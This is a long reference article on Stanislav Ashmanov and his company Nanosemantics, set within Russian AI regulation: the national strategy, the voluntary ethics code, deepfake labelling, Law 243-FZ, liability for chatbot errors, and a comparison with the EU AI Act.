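# Stanislav Ashmanov on the regulation of artificial intelligence in Russia

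## Ashmanov, his company and Russia's voluntary AI rules

Stanislav Ashmanov is a Russian software executive, a mathematician by training, and the leading figure at Nanosemantics, a company founded in 2005 that makes chatbots, speech recognition and synthetic speech. Russia had no general law on artificial intelligence until July 2026. Before then it relied mainly on a national AI strategy, which President Vladimir Putin approved in 2019, and a voluntary Code of Ethics, which companies began to sign in October 2021. Nanosemantics signed the Code. It has also taken state money and sold its systems to the state, so Ashmanov has had a large stake in what the rules contain.

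### Career and namesakes

Ashmanov studied mathematics at Moscow State University from 2009 to 2015, according to The Org's *Stanislav Ashmanov*, a short business directory profile. In 2013 he was writing software at Lexy, which shares its name with a home voice assistant that Nanosemantics helped to develop. He co-founded Ashmanov Neural Networks in 2015. It is unclear exactly when he was chief executive of Nanosemantics. The Org dates the role from 2015 to 2018 but still gives it as his title, and a September 2018 press release, SOVA's *The Relevance of Privacy in the Digital Age* (2018), names him as the company's head. He also became founding president of the SOVA Foundation in 2018. SOVA stands for Smart Open Virtual Assistant, the open-source voice assistant that later brought in Nanosemantics' largest known state investment.

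The same sources also mention Igor Ashmanov, born in 1962, who founded Nanosemantics with his wife, Natalya Kasperskaya, and has sat on several government working groups on the digital economy. BFM.ru's *Касперская* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Kasperskaya questioned why Russia needed its AI law in the form it then had. Her shared business with Stanislav Ashmanov does not show that he agrees.

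The other namesake is Igor's father, Stanislav Aleksandrovich Ashmanov, a mathematician who also studied and taught at Moscow State University. He died in October 1994, according to *Профессор кафедры ИО*, a university biography from ВМК МГУ, so anything said about AI rules under the name Stanislav Ashmanov comes from the younger man.

### What the company has at stake

Chatbots are the oldest part of Nanosemantics' business. In its brochure the company claims more than 180 staff and 115 projects, and its client list includes the state-controlled banks VTB and Sber, the power company RusHydro and the Ministry of Digital Development. That ministry drafted the AI bill of March 2026, so one of the company's main rule-makers has also been its customer. A duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine, or a rule on who pays when a bot gives a bank's customer a wrong answer, would directly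 affect what the company sells.

In March 2022 the company's speech recognition and synthesis systems entered the state register of Russian software, which gives them an advantage in public procurement. In June 2026 the company connected both to the anti-fraud system of Energobank, a regional bank in Tatarstan, according to CNews' *«Наносемантика» внедрила речевые технологии в антифрод-систему АКБ «Энергобанк»* (2026). When the bank spots a suspicious payment, the customer must be reached quickly to confirm that it is genuine. Contact-centre staff have traditionally done this, and the new system automates it by voice. The system is meant to protect customers, but it also has a synthetic voice discuss money with them, which is arguably where disclosure matters most.

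The company has also worked on imitating particular people. In April 2022 it ran a hackathon, a short programming contest, with MIREA – Russian Technological University, in which 17 teams tried to build software that could reproduce a given person's voice. The best-known example of such imitation is a chatbot that the far-right Liberal Democratic Party of Russia presented in June 2023, with the voice and personality of Vladimir Zhirinovsky, its leader, who had died the year before. The Moscow Times' *Russian Far-Right Party Unveils AI Chatbot of Deceased Leader* (2023) described its debut at the St Petersburg International Economic Forum, where it could answer questions and make predictions. Its link to Nanosemantics is Ilya Ivanov, one of the company's managers, whom Startup Village's conference biography, *Ilya Ivanov*, describes as a key developer of the "Digital Zhirinovsky" project.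 Anyone drafting a strict rule on deepfakes, meaning synthetic audio, images or video that imitate a real person, would have to decide how to treat a product like this one, where the imitation is open and the person imitated is dead.

The National Technological Initiative, a state programme for new technology markets, also invested 300 million roubles (about $4.6 million at the time) in SOVA in August 2019. Its fund came to hold as much as 49% of Virtual Assistants, the company that develops the system. The founders have since bought the fund's share for an undisclosed price, according to CNews' *Государство вышло из амбициозного ИИ-проекта Касперской, куда вложило треть миллиарда* (4 December 2026), which names Kasperskaya and Stanislav Ashmanov as the main founders. Ashmanov therefore has an interest in AI policy as an owner as well as a manager.

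The marketing for SOVA also touched indirectly on regulation. The 2018 press release focused on devices that listen to their owners, study their preferences and use personal data commercially, and it offered the company's assistant as the solution. This was a sales argument against Amazon, Apple and Google. The release is a company text that proposes no privacy law, so it is weak evidence of what Ashmanov would want legislators to do.

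### The national AI strategy

The strategy is a planning document and places no direct duties on private companies. Putin approved it by Decree No. 490 of 10 October 2019, and it covers the period to 2030. Its stated goals are higher living standards, national security and a competitive economy, including a leading position for Russia in AI. These are to be achieved mostly through industrial policy, with support for research and software, better access to data and hardware, and more trained specialists.

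The strategy treats regulation largely as a condition for growth. It calls for adapting Russian law to dealings between people and AI and for developing ethical rules alongside it. It also warns that excessive regulation would considerably slow the development and adoption of the technology. A voluntary code followed naturally from these aims, since it supplies ethical rules without adding any legal burden.

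Putin revised the strategy on 15 February 2024. The new version has targets for 2030, measured against 2022. Annual sales of AI development services are to reach at least 60 billion roubles, up from 12 billion, and universities are to produce 15,500 AI specialists a year, up from about 3,000. Public trust in AI is to rise from 55% to 80%, a target that a government might pursue through protective rules as well as promotion. The revision also defined large foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which developers build other software, as those with at least one billion parameters (the numerical values that a model acquires in training). The term is central to Law 243-FZ, the AI law of July 2026, which uses the same threshold, as *Что изменит новый российский закон об ИИ для энтузиастов* (2026) explains.

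Funding comes from federal and regional budgets and from outside investors, including state companies. Each winner of a 2025 competition for AI research centres was to receive about 301 million roubles in 2025 and 375 million in 2026, according to Skoltech (2025), a Moscow technical university whose own centre was one of the winners. Industrial partners must cover at least 30% of the budget every year. In nominal terms, SOVA got roughly what one of these centres gets in a year. The SOVA investment was announced two months before the strategy existed and came through a separate programme, so it is better read as a sign of how the state already treated the sector than as a result of the strategy. Nanosemantics has since won smaller amounts from the same programme, including prizes of 20 million and 12 million roubles in February 2022 for software that checks school essays.

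### The Code of Ethics

The AI Alliance, an association of large Russian technology companies that includes Sber and Yandex, wrote the Code with the government's Analytical Centre and the Ministry of Economic Development. Коммерсантъ (2021) reported that the first companies signed it in late October 2021 at a forum on AI ethics, and that eight more joined soon afterwards at the AI Journey conference. Before the Code, only three Russian companies, including Sberbank and Yandex, had such rules. Nanosemantics also signed in 2021. By October 2025 the official list, *Подписанты Кодекса этики в сфере ИИ* (2025), had well over a hundred entries.

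According to its text, the Code (*Кодекс этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта*) covers the design, introduction and use of AI at every stage of a system's life, but only those ethical questions that Russian legislation and technical regulation do not already settle. Its scope therefore narrows as laws and technical regulations settle more of these questions. The Code does not apply to military systems.

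Signatories accept that human interests and rights come first, and that a person is always responsible for the consequences of using an AI system. They are to assess risks, avoid discrimination, protect data and describe truthfully what their systems can do. Under a provision especially relevant to chatbot makers, companies should tell users that they are dealing with AI and let them end the exchange when the conversation affects people's rights or critical areas of their lives. This would seem to cover a call from a bank's anti-fraud robot, but probably not a general product-advice bot. Under the Code, each company decides for itself which conversations qualify.

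A commission oversees the implementation of the Code, and signatories can appoint their own ethics officers to deal with it. Its chairman, Andrey Neznamov, is also chief operating officer of Sberbank's centre for human-centred AI, according to *Team of contributors* (2025), and its executive secretary works at the same centre. They know the technology, but this also means that employees of one of the country's largest AI developers help to judge how well developers behave. Much of the commission's work consists of guidance. *The White Paper on Ethics in AI*, edited by Neznamov (2024), covers 42 ethical issues, including the creation of "digital imitations", a category that presumably includes the digital Zhirinovsky.

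Regulators cannot fine a company for breaking the Code, because it is not a legal act. The Code's website, *AI Ethics Code*, describes it as non-binding and voluntary. A signatory that ignores it risks its reputation and perhaps the goodwill of state customers. A company whose conduct also breaks a law, such as one on personal data, can still be punished under that law, whether or not it has signed the Code.

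Nanosemantics' signature shows that the company was willing to accept these terms, but not what Ashmanov thinks of them. There is no known statement by him on the Code or the strategy, and no known regular forum in which he speaks on policy, although his interviews may contain relevant remarks. The company can speak collectively with others through the AI committee of Otechestvenny Soft, an association of Russian software developers. It has belonged to the committee since 2021.

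The main objection to voluntary codes is that they take the place of law without doing what law does. *Государственное управление и регуляторное пространство в сфере искусственного интеллекта*, a 2022 article on public administration, makes a version of this argument about Russia as a whole. It found that doctrines, strategies and technical standards on AI were more or less complete, at least formally, while actual legal regulation did not exist. On this view, a person harmed by an AI system can cite many principles but no legal rule written for such cases.

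Yulia Kharitonova, a law professor at Moscow State University, makes the usual reply, arguing that it is premature to write principles for AI into legislation while the technology is still growing so fast. In *Принципы разработки технологий искусственного интеллекта и их правовое закрепление*, she observes that legislators at this stage are looking for common approaches and begin by formulating principles. A code has an advantage here because its drafters can change it without going through parliament.

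This is a fair defence of starting with a code, but it is a weaker one of stopping there. It also leaves open what to do about companies that never sign. MGIMO Center for Artificial Intelligence's *Assessment of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence* looked at smaller firms in and around Moscow that are adopting AI quickly but take little part in discussions of its ethics. The researchers surveyed 80 IT companies, which they found through newsletters, industry events and personal contacts. Firms reached in that way are likely to be better connected than most, so the survey may well understate how many businesses the Code passes by. By late 2025 Russian legislators were moving towards binding rules:

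- **November 2025:** the State Duma has before it two bills on the labelling of AI-made video, nos. 1069302-8 and 1069331-8, which the law firm KKMP summarised.
- **18 March 2026:** the Ministry of Digital Development publishes its first bill on state regulation of AI for comment.
- **26 July 2026:** Putin signs Law 243-FZ on support for the development of AI technologies.
- **1 September 2026:** the main provisions of Law 243-FZ take effect.
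- **October 2026:** the ministry announces that it is preparing six decrees under the law, and a separate expert draft on the safe use of AI appears, both of which Российская газета's *Закон для нейросети* (2026) reported.
- **November 2026:** a ministry document on rules for AI development draws criticism in BFM.ru's *Эксперт о новых правилах развития ИИ в РФ* (2026).
- **1 March 2027:** the law's provisions on labelling, developers' duties, the status of models and the use of protected works are due to take effect.

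## Labelling of AI-generated content

Ashmanov has made no known public statement on mandatory labelling or legal limits on deepfakes, including who should be responsible for labels or whether the state could enforce the rules. His company has an interest in the matter because it sells synthetic speech, which some of the Russian proposals cover. It also sells chatbots, but their written replies have fallen outside every main proposal since November 2025.

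In about 2024 the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, began work on a bill to label AI-generated content, initially covering text. Anton Nemkin, a member of its information policy committee, wanted Russian AI services to start by labelling every text they generated, according to Realnoe Vremya's *‘Made using AI’*. This would have put the duty on companies like Nanosemantics. He justified the broad rule by saying that nobody yet knew how to measure AI's share of a text. Airat Khairullin, the minister of digital development in Tatarstan, thought a law would have to settle that question. He asked how much a person must contribute before a joint work counts as human, and whether the rule would cover things people make for private use. Vasil Zakiev, a technology entrepreneur, called labelling tempting but hard to put into practice, and added that he had used AI to produce his own comment.

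### From a duty to an option

Two bills on AI-generated video reached the Duma in November 2025. Bill no. 1069302-8 would amend the law on information, which governs websites and online services, to require a label on video made or altered with AI. Its companion, no. 1069331-8, would make a missing label an administrative offence, which is less serious than a crime and usually punished with a fine. According to KKMP, the responsible committee decided on 14 November 2025 to put the labelling bill before the Duma's Council, which plans the chamber's business. That is an early step, and there is no sign that either bill had become law by December 2026.

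Law 243-FZ is much softer. An earlier version of the government's bill required labelling, but the final version only required platforms to give users the option, BFM.ru reported on 4 July 2026. The rule applies from 1 March 2027 to platforms with more than 500,000 users a day in Russia. They must let people indicate that they used AI to make audio or visual material, but they need not look for such material, as Ekaterina Dashevskaya, a media specialist and spokeswoman for a lawyers' association, explained in Известия' *Кнопка для нейросети* (2026). A user who doesn't add a label breaks no labelling rule. It is unclear what fine a platform would face for not offering the option.

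The retreat had a lot to do with whom the law applies to. Elena Butaeva, who teaches law at the Baltic Federal University, noted in Российская газета that the bill lost eight articles before it was adopted and no longer mentioned users, although it still gave website owners some duties. She suspects that deputies hurried because the industry had asked them to. With users left out, a labelling requirement could have applied only to platforms or developers. Experts who spoke to BFM.ru thought that the option to label might become a matter for self-regulation but would not by itself solve the problem of deepfakes and fraud. Under self-regulation, labelling would be voluntary, like the Code of Ethics.

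Within weeks of the law's signature, a working group of the presidential council on civil legislation proposed bringing users back under the labelling rules. Its draft amendments to Law 243-FZ and the Civil Code would require people to label the images, audio and video they make with AI models. The state would set the format of the warning, but the penalty for omitting it was still undefined when CNews described the draft on 18 August 2026. Experts again doubted that the proposal would do much against deepfakes. The working group cannot itself introduce a bill in the Duma, and nothing suggests that its draft had gone further by December.

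The August draft has the widest reach of the three, and it raises Khairullin's questions. Millions of people use AI to retouch photographs or clean up recordings. A labelling duty on all of them would be very hard to enforce, whereas a few large platforms or developers are easy to find and fine. But only the user knows for certain how the material was made. A platform would have to guess, and would sometimes label work made without AI as synthetic.

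None of these measures forbids deepfakes. Boris Gerasin, a lawyer who specialises in digital matters, told RT (2026) in September that Russian law does not directly ban them, but that the Civil Code limits their use. Voices may be less protected than faces. The Moscow Times (2024) quoted cybersecurity expert Stanislav Goncharov as saying that the law then banned the unauthorised use of a person's image but did not expressly ban audio deepfakes. A ban on deepfakes would need to define them. Vladimir Nikishin, who directs an institute for information and media security at Kutafin Moscow State Law University, notes in *Регулирование генеративного ИИ* (2026) that countries have no common definition of a deepfake, which makes effective measures harder to design.

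### How labels work and fail

A visible label is a caption, a logo or a spoken notice. Anyone who sees or hears it can understand it without special software. It is also the easiest kind to remove, because an editor can crop a picture, blur a corner or cut the first five seconds of a recording. People who don't intend to deceive anyone can also lose the label when they repost a short clip from a longer video.

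Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture or sound, such as the date, device and software. The best-known standard for using metadata to record the origin of media comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The camera or AI tool writes a record of how it made the file, computes a short digital fingerprint of the contents and signs both with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since.

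Alexander Ilyin, the head of a cybersecurity company and an adviser to a committee of the upper house of parliament, recommended such signatures in Вести.ru's *Эксперт* (2026) and said that nobody can erase them, which is too strong a claim. A forger without the key cannot easily alter a signed record unnoticed, but can delete the whole record. Taking a screenshot or re-recording a sound through a microphone removes it automatically, and many websites strip metadata from uploads. The resulting file has no history, like most files already on the internet. The law firm Zunic Law argues that the standard will have limited reach unless platforms, media and AI providers adopt it together.

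Digital watermarks are harder to strip because they are part of the picture or sound itself. The software makes changes too small for a person to notice, in a pattern that a matching detector can find. In his lecture *Маркировка данных* (2025), Yury Markin, a researcher at the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences, traces the idea to thirteenth-century Italy, where papermakers pressed into each sheet a design visible against the light. His slides from May 2026 list proving ownership and tracking distribution among the uses of digital watermarks. For tracking, each copy gets its own mark. A speech company could use such marks to record which customer account produced a clip.

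Watermarks fail too. Heavy compression, added noise or a small change of speed can weaken the pattern until the detector misses it, and someone can run the material through a second AI model that rebuilds it without the mark. Detectors generally recognise only the watermarks they were built for. Open software is probably the largest gap, because a person who runs a voice model on a private computer can often switch the watermark off or choose a model that never had one. A politician's aide could also add an AI watermark to a genuine but embarrassing recording and then dismiss it as fake.

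### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU AI Act divides responsibility for labelling between the company that makes an AI system and the person or organisation that uses it. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable and detectable form. The marking must be effective and robust as far as technically feasible. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt, which partly answers Khairullin's worry about joint work.

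People who use an AI system to make a deepfake must separately disclose that the material is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or altered image, audio or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The "Digital Zhirinovsky" is openly advertised as AI-generated, so it is arguably not a deepfake under this definition, though a clip of it without that explanation might be. Obviously artistic or satirical works need only a lighter form of disclosure. The EU duty does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, so it excludes many users whom the Russian draft of August 2026 would include.

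Article 50 also requires providers to design chatbots and voice robots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. The Code of Ethics contains a similar recommendation for Russian companies in sensitive conversations, but the labelling rule in Law 243-FZ covers audio and visual material on platforms. A Russian copy of Article 50 would therefore matter much more to a maker of chatbots and bank robots than the rule Russia has adopted. The European duty has an exception for systems that the law authorises to detect or prevent crime, and the maker of an anti-fraud robot might try to rely on it.

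Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 50 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving providers of systems already on the market more time to mark their output in machine-readable form.

### A cloned voice on the telephone

Suppose that a fraudster takes a few recordings of a young woman from social media and uses them to clone her voice. He then telephones her mother, a bank customer, and has the cloned voice beg her for an urgent transfer. Such calls are real. Šlerka (2026), in *When Your Clone Calls*, describes one to Sharon Brightwell, an American, in July 2025, in which the display showed her daughter's number and the voice sounded like her daughter's. In Russia the central bank has reported that fraud with deepfakes rose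 2.5-fold in a year, according to PLUSworld's *Deepfakes in the criminals' arsenal. How will Russia respond?*

The November 2025 bills would not cover the call because it contains no video. If the fraudster also used a synthetic face, the labelling bill might apply, although a rule on video "materials" fits a published clip better than a live conversation.

Law 243-FZ covers synthetic audio, but its labelling rule applies to large platforms, not telephone lines. The result would be almost the same if he sent a voice message through a popular messaging service. Even if the service legally counted as a platform, it would only have to offer him a label, which he would decline, and it would not have to check the message.

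The August draft comes closest. On a plain reading, it would require the fraudster to label the audio he makes with an AI model, unless the final wording covers only recordings and leaves out live speech. He would ignore this duty, because a spoken warning at the start of the call would probably have saved the mother's money. A penalty for the missing label would also add little to the punishment he already risks for fraud. The Moscow Times reported that lawyers made the same objection in 2024, when the government was planning rules on deepfakes. They told the newspaper Vedomosti that new legislation might be excessive because the crimes in question already carried criminal penalties.

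A watermark that the voice-cloning software adds automatically is more likely to work, because it does not depend on the fraudster's honesty. It would still have to survive the telephone network. An ordinary call transmits only sound, so metadata would be lost, and traditional lines also cut off the highest and lowest frequencies, which may carry part of a watermark. The mother's phone or her operator would then have to detect that particular watermark and warn her during the call. Article 50 requires the software's maker to add the mark, but does not require telephone operators to look for it.

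If the fraudster imitates the bank instead of the daughter, a label would not separate the criminal call from an honest one, because banks now use synthetic voices too. Energobank, for example, uses Nanosemantics' software for calls to check suspicious payments. A fraudster might even announce that he is the bank's AI assistant to sound official. Hanging up and dialling the number on the back of the card is a better way for the customer to check that the call comes from the bank than relying on any AI label.

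### The case for labelling

The example is a hard case for labelling because it involves a determined criminal on a private line. Labels work better in public, where most people who post synthetic material have no criminal intent and would follow a clear rule. Labels would also help viewers. In 2025 MWS AI, a subsidiary of the telecoms group MTS, showed 1,600 adults ten photographs, four of them AI-made. *«Регуляторный топор» против фейков* (2026), an article in a banking magazine, reports that more than 60% could not tell the fakes from the real pictures and 81% took one of the fakes for genuine. The test used still images and provides little evidence about voices, but it undercuts the view that an attentive public can manage without labels.

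The number of deepfakes in circulation also seems to be growing quickly. Dialog Regions, a Russian organisation that tracks false content online, found 24 in 2023, 84 in 2024 and 627 in 2025, including 288 in the last quarter, according to its 2026 presentation. Some of the rise may be due to more thorough searching. The 2025 total is tiny compared with the 8 million false items of all kinds that the organisation reported for that year. A review of foreign practice for the Russian government's working group on deepfakes cites 8 million deepfakes in 2025, based on data from commercial firms. These estimates are too far apart to be counts of the same thing, so they are a poor basis for deciding how strict a rule should be.

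A stronger argument for compulsory labelling is that it is simple to enforce. To punish a deceptive video under ordinary law, the authorities generally have to show that it harmed someone or that its maker meant to deceive. Under a labelling duty, they need only show that the video is synthetic and has no label, and a platform could remove it on the same ground. The voluntary option in Law 243-FZ lacks this advantage. It may also mislead people slightly, because once honest users label their work, viewers may start to assume that anything without a label is real.

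Watermarks also help after a fraud has taken place. If the mother or her bank recorded the call, and the cloning service had put a different watermark in each account's output, investigators could ask the service who had made the voice. This would not catch a fraudster who ran open software at home, but many criminals use whatever is cheap and convenient. A watermarking rule would apply to companies that make synthetic speech, including Nanosemantics. These companies are far fewer, and much easier to inspect, than the users who would have to label content under the August draft.

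## The AI law, liability for harm and the European comparison

Ashmanov is not known to have said publicly whether Russia needs a general AI law, who should be liable for harm done by an AI system, or how much rules slow the industry. He is also not known to have commented on the EU AI Act. These are practical questions for a company that sells chatbots to banks, and the Russian government changed its position on most of them in 2026. In March it proposed regulating AI in general and specifying who is liable when a system causes harm. The law that parliament passed in July covers only large models and does not address liability for harm.

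### The March 2026 draft

The Ministry of Digital Development took comments on its draft bill until 15 April. According to *Russia Unveils New AI Bill*, a briefing by the law firm mv.legal, the bill was to take effect on 1 September 2027 and might affect any foreign AI system used in Russia.

The draft divided duties among developers, operators, service owners and users. KKMP explained the roles with examples. A company that connects to someone else's model over the internet and adds its own instructions, filters or document search is an operator. If it also opens the result to outside users, it is a service owner as well. A company that retrains an open model on its own data, changing the model's parameters, may count as a developer. A company with several roles would owe the duties of each.

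Service owners had the most duties. They had to tell people they were dealing with AI, label synthetic content, set rules of access, block unlawful uses and state in the user agreement who owned the output. Digital Watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework* (2026) reported that operators had to test their systems for uses that could break Russian law. A service with more than 500,000 users a day also had to register with Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, keep messages for six months and other user information for three years, and hand data to the authorities on request. T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt* argued that the bill was mainly about controlling what people ask and what machines answer. The storage duties partly support this view, although Russian law already imposed them on messaging services.

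Everyone involved would have been liable for the result in proportion to their fault. Developers, operators and service owners would have been liable for an unlawful result if they knew, or should have known, that it was possible. To avoid liability, they would have had to prove that they had followed the law and taken exhaustive measures to prevent the result. An operator that compensated the victim could then have claimed the money back from the model's developer. KKMP advised companies to prepare by documenting their systems, running tests, recording incidents and naming responsible officers.

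"Exhaustive" sets a high standard. A developer can nearly always run another test or add another filter before releasing a language model, so the courts would have had to decide how much was enough.

### From the draft to Law 243-FZ

More than 150 experts took part in the consultation. They included representatives of the oil company Rosneft, the grid company Rosseti, the mobile operator MegaFon and the Association of European Businesses, according to Meduza's *Russian businesses warn AI regulation bill would raise costs* (2026), which cites the business outlet RBC. Large companies and business associations warned of serious risks to business and the public, including higher costs and less access to advanced technology. Several of them mainly buy AI, so the warnings did not reflect only developers' interests. Under the draft, an oil company that built an internal tool on a bought model could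 have become an operator.

The presidential council on civil legislation objected on different grounds. It found that parts of the bill contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

A much softer version went to a government commission on 22 June. BFM.ru reported that it concentrated on foundation models and would not ban foreign ones. www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) listed responsibility for a neural network's results among the matters the drafters had left to later by-laws. But a government decree cannot override the Civil Code, so changing who pays a victim would need another law.

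The bill reached the Duma on 25 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Russia* (2026), and passed its third reading on 8 July. The upper house approved it on 17 July, Interfax reported, and Putin signed it nine days later. It has only 13 articles. The drafters had dropped the ban on cross-border AI systems, the rules on liability and the provisions on copyright in AI-made works. They had also dropped the category of "trusted" models, which in March were to be the only ones allowed in state information systems and on the state's most important critical infrastructure.

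The remaining provisions apply to large foundation models. To qualify, a model must pass the billion-parameter threshold, serve as a basis for various kinds of software and suit many different tasks. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) lists YandexGPT, Sber's GigaChat, ChatGPT and DeepSeek as examples. Narrower systems, such as a speech recogniser built for one purpose, would not be covered, however widely banks used them.

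### Kasperskaya's criticism and the law's defenders

Natalya Kasperskaya, who heads the security company InfoWatch and chairs the board of Otechestvenny Soft, repeatedly attacked the bill as it went through. In June she said its definition of AI would cover Microsoft Excel, according to Nakanune.ru's *Касперская* (2026). On 2 July she complained that the government had suddenly introduced it without public hearings, in the interests of business, while a Duma working group was writing its own bill. She made her main objection on 8 July, when she told BFM.ru that the law was originally meant to contain the risks of neural networks but now only prescribed the use of the technology. Three days later she called the passage of the bill in a week unprecedented for the IT industry and said it ignored experts' opinions.

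The law does define AI loosely, as technology that imitates human cognitive functions and gets results comparable to a person's or better. A spreadsheet arguably does that with arithmetic. But the law's duties apply to large foundation models, not to programs like Excel, so the loose definition does little harm for now. If the bill arrived on 25 June, the "week" was actually 13 days, which is still short for a country's first AI law. Her point about risk is much harder to answer. Kirill Chernovol, a researcher quoted in the Gaidar Institute's *Kirill Chernovol commented on the adoption of the AI law in Russia* (2026), noted that the law endorses a risk-based approach without setting grades of risk or specifying who is responsible for damage.

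The law's defenders mostly argued that it had a different purpose. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said the government wanted "to give Russian AI its own color" and encourage its use in critically important fields, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). He also said that models must fully comply with Russian law and traditional values. Senator Alexei Pushkov, who chairs the upper house's commission on information policy, told Вести.ru that this first law was only the beginning. His remark partly answers Kasperskaya, since it concedes that more rules are needed, but it doesn't explain why support for the industry had to come before protection for the people who use its products. Some in the market acknowledged that parts of the new version were questionable but still preferred it to the old one.

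### Sovereign and national models

The law creates two privileged kinds of large model, "sovereign" and "national". For both, the Russian state or a Russian citizen with no other nationality must hold more than half the votes in the developer. Both must process users' requests and store data in Russian data centres owned by Russian companies. The state must also confirm that each model complies with Russian law and with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

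Sovereign and national models differ in how much foreign technology they may contain. A Russian company must carry out every stage of a sovereign model's development and be able to reproduce the whole process, including training. A national model may use foreign components if they carry an open-source licence. Denuo points out that businesses often build on open models such as the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek, so a national model is probably more realistic for a smaller company. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) calls a national model a simplified version of a sovereign one.

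Developers of either kind can get state support, and they can train on copyrighted works without the owner's consent if they obtained a copy lawfully or the work is openly available. In return, they must secure the model, set rules for its operation and keep technical documentation.

The greatest advantage may be a protected market. The government can decide where only sovereign or national models are allowed. Systems already running on large models on 1 March 2027 would be exempt until September 2032 if they keep and process their data in Russia. A firm that builds chatbots might not need either status itself, but if the government applied the restriction to banking, the firm could offer banks only sovereign or national models. The obvious candidates are models from Sber and Yandex. Sber, already a client of Nanosemantics, could also become its supplier.

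In late November 2026 the ministry named four areas in which it wanted to make Russian models compulsory, according to SecurityLab's *Российский ИИ по обязанности* (2026), which remarked that foreign AI is sometimes better. The next day Ведомости' *Минцифры разработало правила для развития ИИ* (2026) reported that the ministry had worked with industry specialists to write documents that set requirements for large foundation models and a procedure for granting them sovereign and national status. The documents are drafts for public discussion and may still change. An expert told BFM.ru that they could slow the development of Russian models by creating many bureaucratic obstacles for companies.

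### A bank's chatbot gives bad advice

Suppose a small firm uses another company's large language model to build a chatbot for a bank. The firm adds instructions, a search through the bank's documents and a chat window for the bank's website. A customer asks whether she can close her deposit early without losing interest. The bot wrongly tells her that she can, so she closes it and loses 90,000 roubles.

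| Party | Likely role under the March 2026 draft | Position under Law 243-FZ |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | Developer | Covered, with safety duties only if the model is sovereign or national |
| Chatbot firm | Operator, or also developer if it retrained the model | Mostly outside, unless it develops the model further |
| Bank | Service owner, and perhaps also operator | Mostly outside, though it may have to tell users who owns the bot's output |
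| Customer | User | No duties |

Some entries are uncertain because KKMP's examples concern a company that both builds and runs a system. Here the firm builds it, but the bank might run it on its own servers. The bank could then be both operator and service owner, and the firm might be only a contractor with no role under the draft.

If the firm is the operator, the draft's rules would work roughly as follows. A court first decides whether bad advice is an "unlawful result", which it may be, because consumer law requires a bank to describe its services correctly. All three companies should have known that language models sometimes invent answers, so each would have to show that it took exhaustive measures. If the bank had given the firm an outdated list of charges, the firm had not tested questions about deposits, and the model company had documented its model's limits poorly, a court might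 put 60% of the fault on the bank, 30% on the firm and 10% on the model company. Their shares would be 54,000, 27,000 and 9,000 roubles. If the firm had paid the customer, it could claim against the model company. KKMP describes no similar right for a service owner, so the bank would have to rely on its contracts.

Law 243-FZ contains none of this. Companies can face liability for breaking the law itself, but the authorities have not yet set penalties, according to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026). Even a large fine would go to the state, so the customer would still be without her 90,000 roubles.

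She would have to use ordinary civil law. The obvious defendant is the bank, with which she has a contract. The Civil Code's general rule is that whoever causes harm must compensate for it in full unless they prove that they were not at fault, and consumer law can be stricter. The bank could argue that the correct terms were on its website, or that the chat window warned of possible errors. Air Canada tried a similar defence after its chatbot misled a passenger about a refund, and a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay in 2024. That decision does not bind Russian courts, but they could easily apply its reasoning that a company is responsible for what appears on its own website, whether a person or a program wrote it.

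The dispute between the companies would be harder to settle. The bank would try to recover its loss from the firm under their contract, and the firm would turn to the model company, whose licence may well disclaim any promise of accuracy. A judge would need the chat logs, the version of the documents the bot had searched, and probably an expert to say whether the search or the model had failed. *Legal Mechanisms for Distributing the Responsibility for the Harm* (2025), an article comparing Russian and European law, aims to design a system of subsidiary liability for such cases, in which a second party pays if the first does not. This would help the customer most if the company she sued had gone bankrupt, which is more likely for a small firm than for a bank.

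### Comparison with the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sorts systems by use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring and harmful manipulation, and treats other uses as high-risk, including selecting job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. Chatbots and deepfakes are mainly subject to disclosure duties, and most other systems have few or no duties. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful. Under Law 243-FZ, the first criteria are the model's size and versatility. A small model that rejects loan applications would probably be high-risk in the EU but unregulated by the Russian law, which could still cover a billion-parameter model that writes poems.

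Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, the provider must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible and test its accuracy and security. It must then complete a conformity assessment, which in many cases it may carry out itself. Russia's security and documentation duties look similar but apply only to developers of sovereign and national models, who accept them in exchange for privileges.

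EU fines for banned practices reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Most other breaches carry the same maximum fine as a breach of Article 50. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Under the Act as adopted, most high-risk duties were to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a company planning to sell in the EU cannot safely rely on the dates in the 2024 text.

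The Russian and European systems are closer on compensation than Chernovol's comparison might suggest. Melnikova (2024), in *Наднациональное правовое регулирование искусственного интеллекта*, described a European plan with two tracks, one for the duties of companies and one for civil liability, with presumptions to help distribute responsibility. The first became the AI Act, but the Commission dropped its proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. The EU's new product liability rules cover software, for products sold from 9 December 2026, but they compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial loss. In Germany or France, the customer with the closed deposit would therefore have to rely mainly on national contract and consumer law, much as she would in Russia. The AI Act would treat the bot as a chatbot that must be identified as such, unless it also assessed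 her for a loan.

### Would lighter rules help Russian developers?

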